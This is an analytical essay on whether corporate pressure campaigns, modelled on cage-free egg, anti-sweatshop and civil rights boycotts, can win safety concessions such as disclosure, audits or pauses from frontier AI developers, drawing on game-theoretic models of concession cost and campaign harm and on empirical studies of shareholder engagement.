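# The cost of concessions in cage-free and sweatshop campaigns compared with frontier AI safety measures

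## The argument that AI companies are harder to pressure because safety costs more

A corporate campaign is organised pressure on a named company to meet a stated demand. It is a form of private politics, the attempt to change a company's conduct by pressing it directly rather than through government. Animal welfare groups have used corporate campaigns to win promises from food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and labour and student groups have used them against clothing brands that bought from sweatshops. More recently, a few groups have tried them on frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Food and clothing companies could usually afford what campaigners asked for, but some of what safety campaigners want from AI developers, such as halting development for a time, could cost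 far more.

An early statement of why this might matter comes from an August 2023 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good on the basis of evidence. *Corporate campaigns work* (Harris, 2023) proposed that AI safety groups copy animal advocates, who had won about 3,000 corporate policies in a decade. In Harris's view, expert institutes advised on AI policy and protest groups called for a moratorium, but nobody employed permanent staff to keep up pressure on particular companies. Tyler Johnston, who had recently left a corporate campaigns job at The Humane League, an animal welfare group, replied the next day. Johnston liked the idea but had one persistent worry about it.

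### Johnston's argument

The argument starts from a general rule that a company gives in to a campaign when it expects to lose at least as much by refusing as by meeting the demand. The expected loss from refusing is its campaign harm, and the expected loss from meeting the demand is its concession cost. Economists have formal models of the same choice, but Johnston offered the rule as a rough description and thought it explained most of the variation in which companies yield.

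A food company can switch to cage-free eggs within weeks or months and then pay somewhat more for one ingredient among many. That cost is low, but Johnston thought it more important that the company can work out in advance the most it will have to pay. Campaigners then know roughly how much trouble they have to cause.

Johnston doubted that either point holds for AI. If the technology is worth as much as developers seem to believe, falling even slightly behind a rival could be ruinous, and no one can say how large the losses would be. Johnston's example was Google, which held over 90% of web search and still went into a "code red" when Microsoft's Bing released a chatbot. (Google had declared the code red about two months earlier, in response to ChatGPT.) If Johnston is right, campaigners would have to threaten an enormous financial loss before a developer adopted meaningful safety measures.

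The Google example is evidence that the company feared a loss, not that it suffered one. This matters less than it seems, because the rule concerns what a company expects to lose. A bigger problem is that an "unbounded" cost is not necessarily too expensive. No company can lose more than it is worth, so "unbounded" must mean that a developer cannot name a useful ceiling. But a cost with a very high ceiling can still be small on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-week delay costs a developer $10 million for certain and carries a one in a thousand chance of losing a further $10 billion. The expected cost is $20 million, which a large campaign might match. Johnston's conclusion holds only if the bad outcome is fairly likely or executives give the worst case more weight than its probability warrants.

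Johnston also assumed, in a footnote, that meaningful safety measures are costly, and added that if they were cheap, friendly collaboration with the companies would probably be enough to get them adopted.

### The caveats, and a partial retreat

Johnston acknowledged several limits. The rule came from campaign experience and speculation, with no statistical analysis behind it. People at companies sometimes just want to do the right thing. The harm a campaign does is hard to estimate because it comes through press coverage, staff morale, business partners and future regulation. The cost of conceding is also uncertain. Good publicity from cage-free eggs offsets some of it, but a company that gives in may look like an easy target for the next demand, which adds to the cost.

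Harris replied within hours that if a few months' delay is so damaging to a company racing other developers, then anything that threatens to cause one is a powerful way to put pressure on it. Harris also suggested choosing targets with more to lose. Past boycotts of one company's whole product range seemed to have worked better than boycotts of one product across all companies, so Microsoft might be more vulnerable over its chatbot than OpenAI, a more specialised company, would be over ChatGPT.

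Less than three weeks later Johnston wrote that this had left him "much less certain". Rising stakes increase the cost of safety measures, but they also increase the cost of bad press and other setbacks. This is a good reply, but it works only if campaigners can make a developer lose time, as the concession would. With a petition, a company loses some goodwill. To delay it by weeks, campaigners would have to drive away researchers, hold up a data centre or bring in a regulator, and neither writer had evidence on how often protest does any of these.

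Greg Colbourn, another commenter, thought the comparison with eggs went wrong at an earlier step. A food executive gives up money for the sake of hens, but an AI executive who believes the technology could kill everyone would be giving it up to survive, and so ought to be easier to persuade to stop. Still, Colbourn was not hopeful that companies would stop without regulation and international treaties. Johnston's rule leaves out the survival motive because it counts only the company's finances. That motive may be real, but each executive can also reason that a rival will build the same system anyway.

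### How the cage-free campaigns ran

The cage-free campaigns are the main evidence for the claim that cheap demands succeed. Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the work, describes the tactics in *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* Campaigners first asked for a meeting and tried to get a pledge cooperatively. If the company held out, they showed it the campaign they were about to launch, and in many cases that was enough to get the pledge. Otherwise they went public with petitions, videos of caged hens, protests outside shops and advertisements around the company's headquarters. They also bought shares and filed shareholder resolutions. For the most stubborn targets they recruited celebrities, including Brad Pitt and Ryan Gosling.

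The large American cage-free pledges came in quick succession, after a decade of preparation. From about 2005, students got universities to buy cage-free eggs, and a few companies such as Whole Foods and Unilever made early pledges. California voters passed a measure against battery cages in 2008, and a later state law extended the standard to all eggs sold there from January 2015. The big catering firms made pledges that year, and McDonald's did so in September. Other fast food chains followed within months. In 2016, with new grants, the campaigners won pledges from Walmart, Kroger and the rest of the 25 largest American grocers.

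The promises have since changed how farmers keep hens, at least partly. *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025), published by the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, counts over 3,400 companies worldwide with cage-free commitments. The cage-free share of American hens rose from 10% to 46%, which the funder credits largely to the campaigns. The funder also notes that some companies did not fulfill their pledges by the dates they had set.

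Two features of this history complicate Johnston's reading. First, campaigners spent a decade bringing down the cost of the concession. Fast food chains that agreed to buy 2% to 5% cage-free eggs gave producers a reason to build cage-free barns, as did the California law, so a full pledge was easier to fulfil by 2015 than it would have been ten years earlier. Second, campaigners worked through one sector at a time, which made companies feel pressure to follow their competitors. A chain whose rivals have all pledged loses few customers by pledging too. This comes close to a matched concession, one that competitors make at the same time so that none loses business to the others. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that much or all of the later success may have been inevitable once the first companies had moved.

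Anti-sweatshop campaigners made more varied demands than cage-free campaigners. From the 1990s, they pressed Nike, Gap and other brands to take responsibility for factories the brands did not own. They wanted brands to adopt codes of conduct, admit outside inspectors, publish the names of suppliers, and ensure that workers got better pay and safer buildings. A code of conduct costs a brand very little, but higher wages raise the price of every shirt by an amount the brand can estimate.

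### What safety campaigners ask of AI developers

Demands on AI developers vary at least as much, and they fall into three classes based on what the company has to give up.

The cheapest safety measures are paperwork and disclosure, such as publishing a safety policy, reporting test results and stating who is responsible for what. Johnston later founded The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for such measures. Its first campaign, in 2024, targeted Cognition, a startup valued at $2 billion that sells an autonomous coding agent, and demanded that it publish a policy on how it tests its product for dangerous abilities. When a commenter asked why the group had not targeted the developers of the underlying models, Johnston answered that the resources needed to win probably grow with the size of the target, and that Cognition was small enough that it could not ignore a campaign. Animal groups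 had started the same way, with foie gras in local restaurants. Cognition responded with an acceptable use policy, but The Midas Project judged that the campaign had not yet been strong enough. A policy document cannot cost such a company much, so this case suggests that a campaign must also harm the company to win even a cheap concession.

Paperwork can also commit a company to later action. Johnston notes that sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to adopt safety frameworks. A framework may contain a pause condition, a stated finding or threshold at which the developer would stop training or releasing models. Signing costs little, but honouring the condition later could be very expensive.

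Testing and safeguards (technical measures that stop people from misusing a released model) make up a middle category. They include evaluations before release, outside audits, filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and protection against theft. These take staff and computing power, and a developer can budget for them much as a restaurant chain budgets for eggs, except where a test delays a release. In 2023 Johnston saw a different obstacle, that nobody had settled what a good audit consisted of. Food companies would happily promise to care about animals but were much more reluctant to promise a named standard, and he feared that AI companies would do the same. Animal groups had once got round this problem by asking companies to pledge to use whichever chicken breeds a trusted certifier approved after finishing its research, but AI safety had no such certifier.

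Delays and pauses are the most expensive class of concession, and street protests have concentrated on them. PauseAI (2026) reports that more than 300 people marched through London on 28 February 2026 to ask the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international rules. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that activists rallied in 50 American cities in October for a freeze on development, directing their demands at Congress as much as at the companies. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, over 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters. *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (Kennedy and Lara, 2026) reports that some of them wanted companies to ban recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor;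 such a ban has no end date.

Some campaigners have changed their demand for a pause to address the problem Johnston raised. Stop The AI Race, a group that marches on the companies' San Francisco offices, has a single demand, which is that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other lab does the same. Because the concession is matched, no company that keeps the promise falls behind another, and the remaining cost is the income they all forgo. A company also gives up almost nothing when it makes the promise, because the pause begins only once every rival has agreed. Organisers pointed out that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2026 that he was open to a conditional pause. SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, objected that the Chinese companies would also have to agree, which it thought seemed impossible. If it is,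 companies could make the promise without ever having to pause.

Johnston's argument applies to only some of these classes, so it does not fully support its conclusion. The fear of falling behind without limit applies to delays and pauses, and to testing only to the extent that testing takes time. It gives no reason to expect a developer to refuse to publish a document or pay for an audit.

### Evidence that can test the argument

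Formal models can show whether the rule is consistent, and how it changes when a company does not know how long campaigners will persist or worries about looking weak, but they cannot show what companies actually do. Statistical studies of many campaigns can check whether campaigners win cheap demands more often than expensive ones. These studies are prone to selection bias because campaigners choose targets they expect to beat, as The Midas Project did, and companies that concede after seeing the campaign plan may never appear in the data. Cost studies of eggs, chicken and clothing can test whether those concessions were as cheap as Johnston supposed, and figures from AI developers can do the same for safeguards and delays.

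The most direct evidence is how AI companies have responded to pressure. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined how institutions responded to explicit demands over AI systems in 43 disputes. It concludes that how an institution weighs the cost of complying against the cost of resisting can matter at least as much as the protest's visibility. Institutions moved fast when a low-cost alternative was available. Within days, the British government dropped an algorithm that had lowered school-leavers' grades and went back to teachers' assessments. By contrast, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments and a hunger strike against Anthropic got a symbolic response or none.

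This fits Johnston's argument and another explanation equally well. In the quick cases, identifiable people had already been harmed and it was clear which institution was to blame. The pause letter concerned future harm, and its demand went against the commercial direction of a whole industry. Pi and colleagues name both obstacles, but their cases do not show how much each one mattered. They also give no cost figures, and they drew their cases from disputes that had attracted public attention. A fairer test would compare expensive and cheap demands about the same kind of harm, made of the same companies by campaigners of similar strength.

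## Models of when a company gives in

*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) formally models the same comparison of losses as the campaigners' rule that Johnston wrote down sixteen years later. Johnston asked whether a company would accept a given demand, but in Baron and Diermeier's model the activist chooses the demand, knowing what it will cost the company. This changes what one should expect cost to predict.

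### When the activist sets the demand

The model has a company and an activist group. The company has a present practice, x_0, which might be the share of its eggs that come from uncaged hens. A higher x pleases the activist and lowers the company's profit, written π(x). The activist makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer with three parts: a demand x_D, a reward r that the company receives if it agrees (public praise, for instance), and a harm h that it suffers if it refuses. The company concedes if

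π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x_0) − h

The left side is the company's payoff if it gives in, and the right side is its payoff if it holds out. Rearranging gives π(x_0) − π(x_D) ≤ r + h, so the company concedes when the concession cost is at most the reward plus the campaign harm, which is Johnston's rule with a reward added.

Some companies never do this sum. Baron and Diermeier suppose that a company is responsive with probability p, and that with probability 1 − p it is recalcitrant and refuses everything. The activist knows p but cannot tell which kind of company it faces. It pays for the reward only if the company concedes, and it has to carry out the harm only if the company refuses. Its expected gain from the campaign, compared with doing nothing, is therefore

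G = p[v(x_D) − v(x_0) − c(r)] − (1 − p)g(h)

where v(x) is the value the activist puts on the company's practice, c(r) is what it costs the activist to deliver the reward, and g(h) is what it costs to inflict the harm.

The linear case can be solved by hand. Let each unit of change be worth γ to the activist and cost the company η. Let the reward cost the activist αr² and the harm βh², so that each further bit of praise or pressure is harder to produce than the last. The activist has no reason to leave the company better off than it needs to be, so it asks for as much as the offer will bear:

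η(x_D − x_0) = r + h

One more unit of reward buys 1/η more change, worth γ/η to the activist, and costs 2αr at the margin. Both the benefit and the cost arise only if the company concedes, so p drops out and the best reward is γ/(2ηα). One more unit of threatened harm buys the same extra change, but the benefit arrives with probability p and the cost, 2βh, with probability 1 − p. The best harm is therefore pγ/(2ηβ(1 − p)). Adding the two and dividing by η gives the size of the demand:

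x_D − x_0 = γ(pα + (1 − p)β) / (2η²αβ(1 − p))

The company's cost per unit, η, appears squared because it counts against the activist twice. When change is expensive, a given amount of pressure buys less of it, and because it buys less, the activist applies less pressure. The expected gain also falls with the square of η:

G = (γ²/4η²) × [p/α + p²/(β(1 − p))]

Suppose γ = 2, α = β = 1 and p = 0.5. If each unit of change costs the company 1, the activist offers a reward of 1, threatens a harm of 1, demands 2 units of change and expects a gain of 1. If each unit costs 2 instead, the reward and the harm both fall to 0.5, the demand falls to 0.5 units, and the expected gain falls to 0.25. The total concession cost also falls, from 2 to 1, even though each unit costs more.

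Cost affects how much the activist asks for, but the chance of winning stays at 0.5. In both cases, a responsive company accepts because the activist has cut the demand to a size it will accept, and a recalcitrant company refuses.

The company's cost of change can also determine whether an activist campaigns at all, but the linear case shows this only if starting a campaign has a fixed cost. Without one, the activist's gain is always positive, so it would campaign against every company. Real groups have overheads and limited staff. A group that must spend 0.5 to start a campaign would do so when change costs the company 1 per unit, but not when it costs 2.

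All of this assumes the activist can shrink the demand. Suppose it insists on the full 2 units when each costs the company 2. Conceding then costs the company 4, and the cheapest way for the activist to match that is a reward of 2 and a harm of 2. The activist can expect to spend 4 and win change worth 2 on average, so it would lose 2 by campaigning. Some AI safety demands can be shrunk. A company can delay for two weeks instead of six months, or publish a policy instead of delaying. A campaigner who believes only a full halt would help cannot compromise in this way, but may protest anyway with a threat far smaller than the concession cost. Even a responsive company will then refuse, which is the case that worried Johnston.

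### Why a well-chosen demand can still fail

Baron and Diermeier's model assumes that the activist knows exactly what the concession costs, which is unrealistic. Suppose the activist in the first example believes that change costs the company 1 per unit, so it demands 2 units and backs the demand with a reward and harm together worth 2. A responsive company whose true cost is 1.2 per unit would refuse, because conceding would cost it 2.4. If half of all responsive companies have costs above the activist's guess, the success rate drops from 50% to 25%. An activist who realised this would ask for less, and would win more often but gain less each time.

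The win rate falls here when the campaigner cannot estimate the cost of a concession, whether or not that cost is large. Johnston's remark that food companies could work out the most they would have to pay matters for this reason. If a company cannot put an upper limit on the cost, outsiders have little hope of setting a demand just below the most it would accept. A demand with a large but bounded cost is therefore easier to win than the size of the cost suggests.

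The win rate also changes once the company can fight back. In an extension of the model, Baron and Diermeier let the target spend effort f on resisting, and write the activist's chance of success as

q = θh / (θh + f)

where θ is the public's support for the campaign. They do not treat the concession cost as a separate term in this expression, but it enters through f, because a company with more to lose will fight harder. If each unit of resistance costs the company one unit of money, and losing the contest would cost it L, a little calculus shows that it does best to spend √(θhL) − θh. The activist's chance of success is then √(θh/L), as long as L is larger than θh. A company that stands to lose four times θh gets beaten half the time, and one that stands to lose sixteen times θh gets beaten a quarter of the time. Expensive demands do win less often in this version, though the chance falls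 fairly slowly: the stakes have to quadruple for it to halve.

Whether a responsive company fights depends on what it thinks will happen after it gives in. Baron and Diermeier find that if the activist can credibly promise not to make further demands, responsive companies concede immediately and only recalcitrant ones fight. Without that promise, responsive companies fight too. Johnston counted the risk of looking like an easy target as part of the concession cost, and in the formal model this risk can decide whether a responsive company fights. A campaign group known for leaving companies alone once they have kept their word can therefore win concessions that a less predictable group with the same budget cannot.

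In the linear case, the ratio of reward to harm is (1 − p)β/(pα), so the activist relies more on threats when the company is more responsive. This is because the activist has to deliver the reward every time the company concedes, but doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. Baron and Diermeier add that rewards can backfire by making the industry more profitable and so attracting investment to the practice the activist opposes.

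### Threats that may be bluffs

*Activists and Corporate Behavior in Food Processing and Retailing* (Hudson and Lusk, 2004) describes a game in which the company does not know whether the activist's threat is serious. The activist first decides whether to threaten a protest, which costs it f in preparation. The company then makes one offer of compliance, worth C, and the activist accepts it or protests. A protest costs the activist t and costs the company k to defend against, and with probability λ it does the company damage of E. For simplicity, Hudson and Lusk assume that the activist also values the change at E.

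A serious activist expects to get λE − t from protesting, so it will accept any offer of at least that much. A bluffer would accept anything and never protest. The company therefore has two sensible options: offer nothing, or offer exactly λE − t to everyone who makes a threat. The offer is the better option if the company thinks the probability that the activist is serious is at least

(λE − t) / (λE + k)

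The company should concede if its estimated probability that the activist is serious is at least the concession cost divided by the sum of that cost and the two sides' protest costs, t + k. If the protest costs total $5 million, the company should make a $5 million concession when it is at least 50% sure that the activist is serious, and a $45 million concession when it is at least 90% sure.

If few activists are serious, the company cannot make an offer to everyone, because that would attract more bluffers, or to no one, because then the bluffers would leave and every remaining threat would be real. Hudson and Lusk show that in equilibrium the company makes an offer with probability f/(λE − t), the cost of making a threat divided by the cost of the concession. Unlike in Baron and Diermeier's basic model, a more expensive concession lowers the activist's chance of getting it. The company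 refuses expensive demands more often because they are more tempting to bluff about. Some serious activists also get no offer, and they protest.

Hudson and Lusk apply the model to McDonald's. In 1999 the animal rights group PETA announced a campaign of billboards, T-shirts and bumper stickers against the chain. McDonald's called the campaign tasteless and predicted that it would fail, but soon announced new standards for the treatment of laying hens. Hudson and Lusk estimate that the standards cost 4 cents per dozen eggs. With 12,000 American restaurants each selling 60 dozen a day, this comes to $10.5 million a year, against annual sales of about $40 billion. They suppose that a successful protest would have cut net income by 2%, or $32 million, and that PETA would have spent $500,000 on it. By their formula, McDonald's had reason to make the offer if it thought the protest had about a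 34% chance of working. (Their own figure, 32.8%, leaves out the $500,000.) If a successful protest would have cut income by only 1%, the required chance is about 69%.

These numbers illustrate the trade-off, but they do not explain why McDonald's conceded. The 2% is an assumption, and nobody knows what the company's executives expected. The comparison also sets a yearly cost against a loss that might happen once. If the protest had hurt McDonald's for only one year, the total extra cost of the eggs would have matched the loss from the protest after about three years. McDonald's presumably expected the harm to last longer, or cared about something besides the income figure.

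Hudson and Lusk's contrasting case is Greenpeace's campaign over genetically modified soya in baby food made by Gerber, which Novartis owned. The cost of keeping modified soya out of a supply chain rises steeply as the permitted trace gets smaller. Novartis agreed to investigate the contamination claims but conceded little else, and Greenpeace protested at its headquarters. This fits the model, but Hudson and Lusk have no figure for what compliance would have cost Novartis, and the two cases could differ in many other ways. One difference is that PETA's request was clear and limited. Hudson and Lusk advise activists to pick a small, well-defined issue so that compliance stays cheap.

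These models also imply ways a group can make its threats credible. It can do more of the work before making the threat, for instance by documenting the harm, which a bluffer would not bother to do. It can also build a record of following through. After McDonald's gave way, PETA turned to Burger King and Wendy's, and both made similar changes. An AI safety group asking for a concession costing hundreds of millions would need a lot of credibility, but most such groups are only a few years old.

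### The campaigns that never happen

Selection bias can badly mislead a researcher who counts wins and losses. The table illustrates this with three invented companies in Baron and Diermeier's linear case, again with γ = 2 and α = β = 1.

| Company | Cost to it of one unit of change (η) | Chance it is responsive (p) | Change demanded | Total concession cost | Activist's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
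| A | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 2 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1 |

An activist with the staff for two campaigns will choose A and C. A researcher who later collects the results will find that campaigns succeeded 50% of the time when the concession cost 2 and 80% of the time when it cost 2.5, and may wrongly conclude that expensive demands do better. The activist took on C despite the higher cost of change there only because C was unusually likely to give in. Company B, where change was just as expensive but the company was less likely to give in, is missing from the data because the activist didn't target it.

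The effect of cost is hard to measure in real campaigns because a researcher would need to know how likely each target was to yield before anyone campaigned against it, and would also need to study the companies that activists passed over. A weak correlation between cost and success is therefore poor evidence that cost does not matter, since activists who consider cost when choosing targets will weaken the correlation.

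Companies also remove themselves from the sample by conceding before a campaign starts. Company A expects to lose 1 in a campaign, whether it suffers the harm or pays 2 for the concession and receives a reward of 1. If it instead moved 0.5 units voluntarily, at a cost of 0.5, the activist would be as well off as after a campaign and would have no reason to start one. The company would be 0.5 better off, and nobody would record a campaign victory. Baron and Diermeier point out that this works only if the company can trust the activist to stay away afterwards. In the linear case, the activist demands 2 more units wherever the company starts, so a company that moves first and is targeted anyway has given up half a unit without reducing the demand.

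Baron later extended this to a market of activists, donors and companies in *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016). In his model, companies range from soft ones, which are vulnerable to a campaign, to hard ones, which are not. Each company has to decide how far to change its practices before it knows whether an activist will target it. Activists expect to gain more from soft companies, so soft companies have to do more to keep them away, and some prefer to risk a campaign. Radical activists can threaten harder companies than moderate activists can, but no activist can threaten the hardest companies, which just maximise their profits.

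Hardness in Baron's sense is about how vulnerable a company is to a campaign, so a company can face an enormous concession cost and still be soft if its customers or staff leave readily. Baron's account therefore doesn't necessarily support Johnston's conclusion about AI developers. Baron also says campaigns can reach hard companies by putting pressure on their suppliers and distributors. For an AI developer, these might include the cloud companies that rent it computing power and the businesses that resell its models.

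Food companies have what Baron calls a degree of safety in numbers, because they far outnumber the activists who campaign against them. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so if they are soft enough for activists to threaten at all, each can expect to be a target and has more reason than a restaurant chain to move early.

Baron's earlier paper, *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (2012), models some activists who threaten companies and others who offer to work with them. When the threat is weak enough that companies would reject the confrontational activist's demands, socially responsible companies end up paired with cooperative activists, and profit-maximising companies face the public campaigns. The public record may therefore over-represent companies that were always going to refuse, although activists' preference for targets likely to give in has the opposite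 effect. The models alone don't show which bias is larger.

### Sorting targets by two costs

In the economists' models, a company compares two totals and picks the smaller loss. The political scientist Joseph Luders, who studied the American civil rights movement, was interested in what targets do when both totals are large. In *The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes* (Luders 2010), he argues that whether a movement's target gives in depends on its concession cost and its disruption cost, his term for campaign harm. He divides each into low and high, which gives four kinds of target.

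| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low campaign harm** | Conformers follow local custom | Resisters hold out firmly |
| **High campaign harm** | Accommodators concede | Vacillators swing between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

Two of Luders's cells, the conformer and the vacillator, add to the models. A conformer has little at stake either way, so it does what its neighbours do, and a campaigner might win it over by changing the neighbours. A vacillator cannot tell whether it would lose more by conceding or by holding out. It does not appear in a game with one offer and one answer, but with time to manoeuvre it can give a little, stall and see whether the pressure fades. Under Luders's scheme, one would expect symbolic responses where a strong campaign makes a very expensive demand.

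The shops of Birmingham, Alabama, show how a target can move between cells. In 1960, as sit-ins spread through the South, the big chains spoke like conformers. The president of Woolworth told shareholders that its stores would keep to "local customs", as Stories of Struggle's *Sit-Ins And Boycotts* recounts, and the head of its rival W. T. Grant said his company could not change these customs. By 1963 a boycott was costing Birmingham's retailers an average of $750,000 a week, according to Time's *The Boycott Road to Rights*. Then protesters filled the downtown pavements and the aisles of the stores, and within three days the merchants agreed to the demands for desegregation, according to The New Republic's *Celebrating Dr. King's Birthday*. Sidney Smyer, the property magnate who led the business side towards the settlement, said that May, "I'm still a segregationist," according to ArcaMax's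 *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*.

Raising the harm evidently moved the merchants, but it is harder to say what the concession cost them. In *Southern Business and Public Accommodations*, the economic historian Gavin Wright argues that desegregation turned out to be extremely good for Southern business, although most business people had resisted it because they believed segregation was more profitable. If Wright is right, the merchants were accommodators by their true costs and closer to vacillators by the costs they perceived. Part of the explanation may be that desegregation paid only when competing shops also desegregated, since a shop acting alone risked losing its white customers. Either way, only the perceived cost, which was wrong, could have influenced their decision.

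This is encouraging for campaigners, since a company may be overestimating what a safety measure would cost it. It is also a difficulty for the theory, because the table can never be wrong if a researcher infers a target's perceived costs from what it did. Luders tried to avoid this problem by using internal documents, interviews and newspaper reports to establish how targets saw their position. For the case studies in Luders (2010), *Local Struggles*, he chose targets whose costs differed in size, to see whether their responses differed as predicted.

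### A minister who would not bend

Turner and De Fazio's *Vacillators or Resisters?* applies the table to the Northern Irish cabinet's response to the civil rights movement of 1968. It draws on the cabinet's minutes, which are unusually good evidence of perceived costs. The movement wanted fair allocation of public housing and universal suffrage in local elections. The two demands were connected because the local vote went to ratepayers and so depended on housing. Companies also had votes.

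On 5 October 1968 police attacked a civil rights march in Derry with batons in front of television cameras. A month later the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, threatened to end all financial agreements with Northern Ireland if it did not settle the voting question, and warned that London could impose universal suffrage itself. Refusing would now do the Northern Ireland government great harm. Conceding looked almost as bad to its unionist ministers, who expected loyalist violence, a revolt among their own voters and a larger Catholic electorate. On 22 November the prime minister of Northern Ireland, Terence O'Neill, announced a plan that reformed housing allocation, created an ombudsman and abolished the company vote, but left out universal suffrage. His government also kept a ban on marches in Derry that the police had called unenforceable. Luders would expect this mixture of partial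 reform and repression from a vacillator.

William Craig, the minister of home affairs, faced much the same pressures as his colleagues but never wavered, and he lost his place in the cabinet because of his resistance. He had suggested the ban himself, although the police had advised letting the march go ahead. He argued that the civil rights movement was a front for the IRA, and proposed stripping local councils of their powers, which would have made the vote less valuable if the movement won it. For Turner and De Fazio, Craig's case shows that Luders's calculation should also include the emotional and ideological costs of giving in.

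They also give the best argument against their own reading, which is that resistance may have been a sensible way for Craig to build a different career. After losing office he led the Ulster Loyalist Association and later founded a party, Vanguard. Craig and Smyer both opposed the protesters' demands on principle, but Smyer's income came from a city that the protests were ruining, while Craig had a following that would reward him for refusing. This difference in interests could explain much of the difference in their behaviour without a separate ideological cost.

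Ideology is easy to add to the formal model. In Baron and Diermeier's version, Craig is one of the recalcitrant targets, and p already allows for such targets but doesn't explain why they refuse. Alternatively, i can stand for the amount a decision-maker would pay, on principle, to avoid giving in, so that the company concedes only if π(x_D) + r − i ≥ π(x_0) − h. In the first worked example, an i of 0.5 that the activist knows about cuts the demand from 2 units to 1.5 and the expected gain from 1 to 0.5. An i of 1 wipes out the gain. As with money costs, the activist demands less if it knows about the objection and loses if it doesn't.

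If any refusal that money does not explain can be attributed to principle afterwards, the theory predicts nothing. The value of i therefore has to be estimated beforehand, from what the decision-makers said and did when no campaign was pressing them. There is some evidence of this kind on Craig, who was still defending his position decades later, when it could no longer advance his career.

The term i can also be negative. Colbourn's survival motive amounts to a negative i on safety demands, because executives who have it would give up some profit to concede. An executive who believes the world is safer if their own company develops advanced AI first would have a positive i on any demand to slow down, for equally sincere reasons. The same person may well have both motives, and which one prevails could depend on whether the demand is for more testing or for a halt.

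## Studies of which campaigns succeed

Several researchers have compared campaigns that won with campaigns that lost, but none put a figure on the cost of the demand before the company responded. They infer the cost from things that are easier to observe, such as the type of request, the features of the company or the politics of the town. The best evidence on cost comes from a shareholder's private requests, which involve almost no public pressure.

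### Requests that change how a company operates

Barko, Cremers and Renneboog (2021), in *Shareholder Engagement on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance*, studied a European asset manager with more than $250 billion under management. Between 2005 and 2014 it completed 847 engagements with 660 companies, mostly by letter, email and telephone. About 6% of its contacts took place in public. The manager wrote down an objective at the start of each engagement and gave itself three years to achieve it. It counted an engagement as successful only if the company met the objective, and 60% succeeded. The researchers checked the recorded outcomes against news reports and company websites and found no errors.

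The fund made two kinds of request. In a transparency request, it asked a company for information. For example, it asked a French cosmetics company about its use of palm oil, learned that the company used little and bought from sustainable sources, and closed the case once the company had published this. In a reorganisation request, it asked a company to change its operations or its board, for instance by installing new technology to manage its water. Companies met 78% of the transparency requests and 44% of the reorganisation requests.

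Part of this gap arose because different kinds of companies received different requests. When Barko and colleagues adjusted for industry, year, region and the companies' size and finances, the gap shrank from 34 percentage points to about 16. The remaining gap came almost entirely from the environmental cases.

| Subject of the request | Transparency requests met | Reorganisation requests met | Reorganisation compared with transparency, after adjustment |
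|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 90 of 106 (85%) | 100 of 252 (40%) | 43 points lower |
| Social | 175 of 241 (73%) | 48 of 126 (38%) | 2 points lower (could be chance) |
| Governance | 54 of 64 (84%) | 42 of 58 (72%) | 12 points higher (could be chance) |
| All | 319 of 411 (78%) | 190 of 436 (44%) | 16 points lower |

The environmental and governance rows fit the idea that cost matters. Changing how a factory handles water takes equipment and money, while replacing a director costs the company very little. The social row is harder to explain. Nearly all the social reorganisation requests concerned human rights and ethics, where companies met fewer requests of either kind, so the subject of the requests accounts for some of the raw gap. The adjusted governance figure is based on only 81 cases.

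Reorganisation is a rough stand-in for cost. A large change takes longer than publishing a report, so some of these requests may have failed because three years was too short. The accounts also don't show that the changes were expensive, since Barko and colleagues found no significant change in profitability after successful reorganisation cases. Either the changes were cheaper than they looked, or the companies that agreed were the ones that could make them cheaply.

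Companies that already had good environmental and social ratings were also more likely to agree. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a success rate about 11 percentage points higher. Barko and colleagues suggest that such companies had most of the know-how and so had less to change, which would be indirect evidence that cost matters. These companies may also care more about the issues.

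The fund could often tell from a company's response to its first approach how the case would end. Two-thirds of the companies responded, and 85% of those eventually did what the fund asked, compared with 8% of those that did not respond. This looks much like Baron and Diermeier's division of companies into responsive and recalcitrant ones. But their model fixes a company's type before the activist makes a demand, whereas a real company may ignore a letter because of the demand in it.

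### Why companies' features are poor evidence of cost

Studies of activist campaigns have mostly explained success by the features of the company and the campaign. In *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, Eesley and Lenox (2006) examined whether companies responded positively to over 600 actions on environmental issues in the United States between 1971 and 2003. The actions came from secondary stakeholders, which are groups such as activists that have no contract with the company. Eesley and Lenox proposed that the response depends on power, legitimacy and urgency, which arise from the combination of the group, its request and the company. Including the request was a step towards including its cost, but none of the three qualities measures that cost. A company can accept that a demand is legitimate and urgent and still find it too expensive.

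Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, studied environmental campaigns against American companies from 1988 to 2003. They examined which companies activists chose and how those companies responded, and based their hypotheses on company features that outsiders can observe.

Such features usually affect both the concession cost and the campaign harm. A heavy polluter has more to clean up and more to be embarrassed about. A large company pays more in total for most changes, though often less relative to its sales, and more people have heard of it. If large companies or heavy polluters gave in more often, that could mean that cost does not matter, or that it matters but the extra harm outweighs it.

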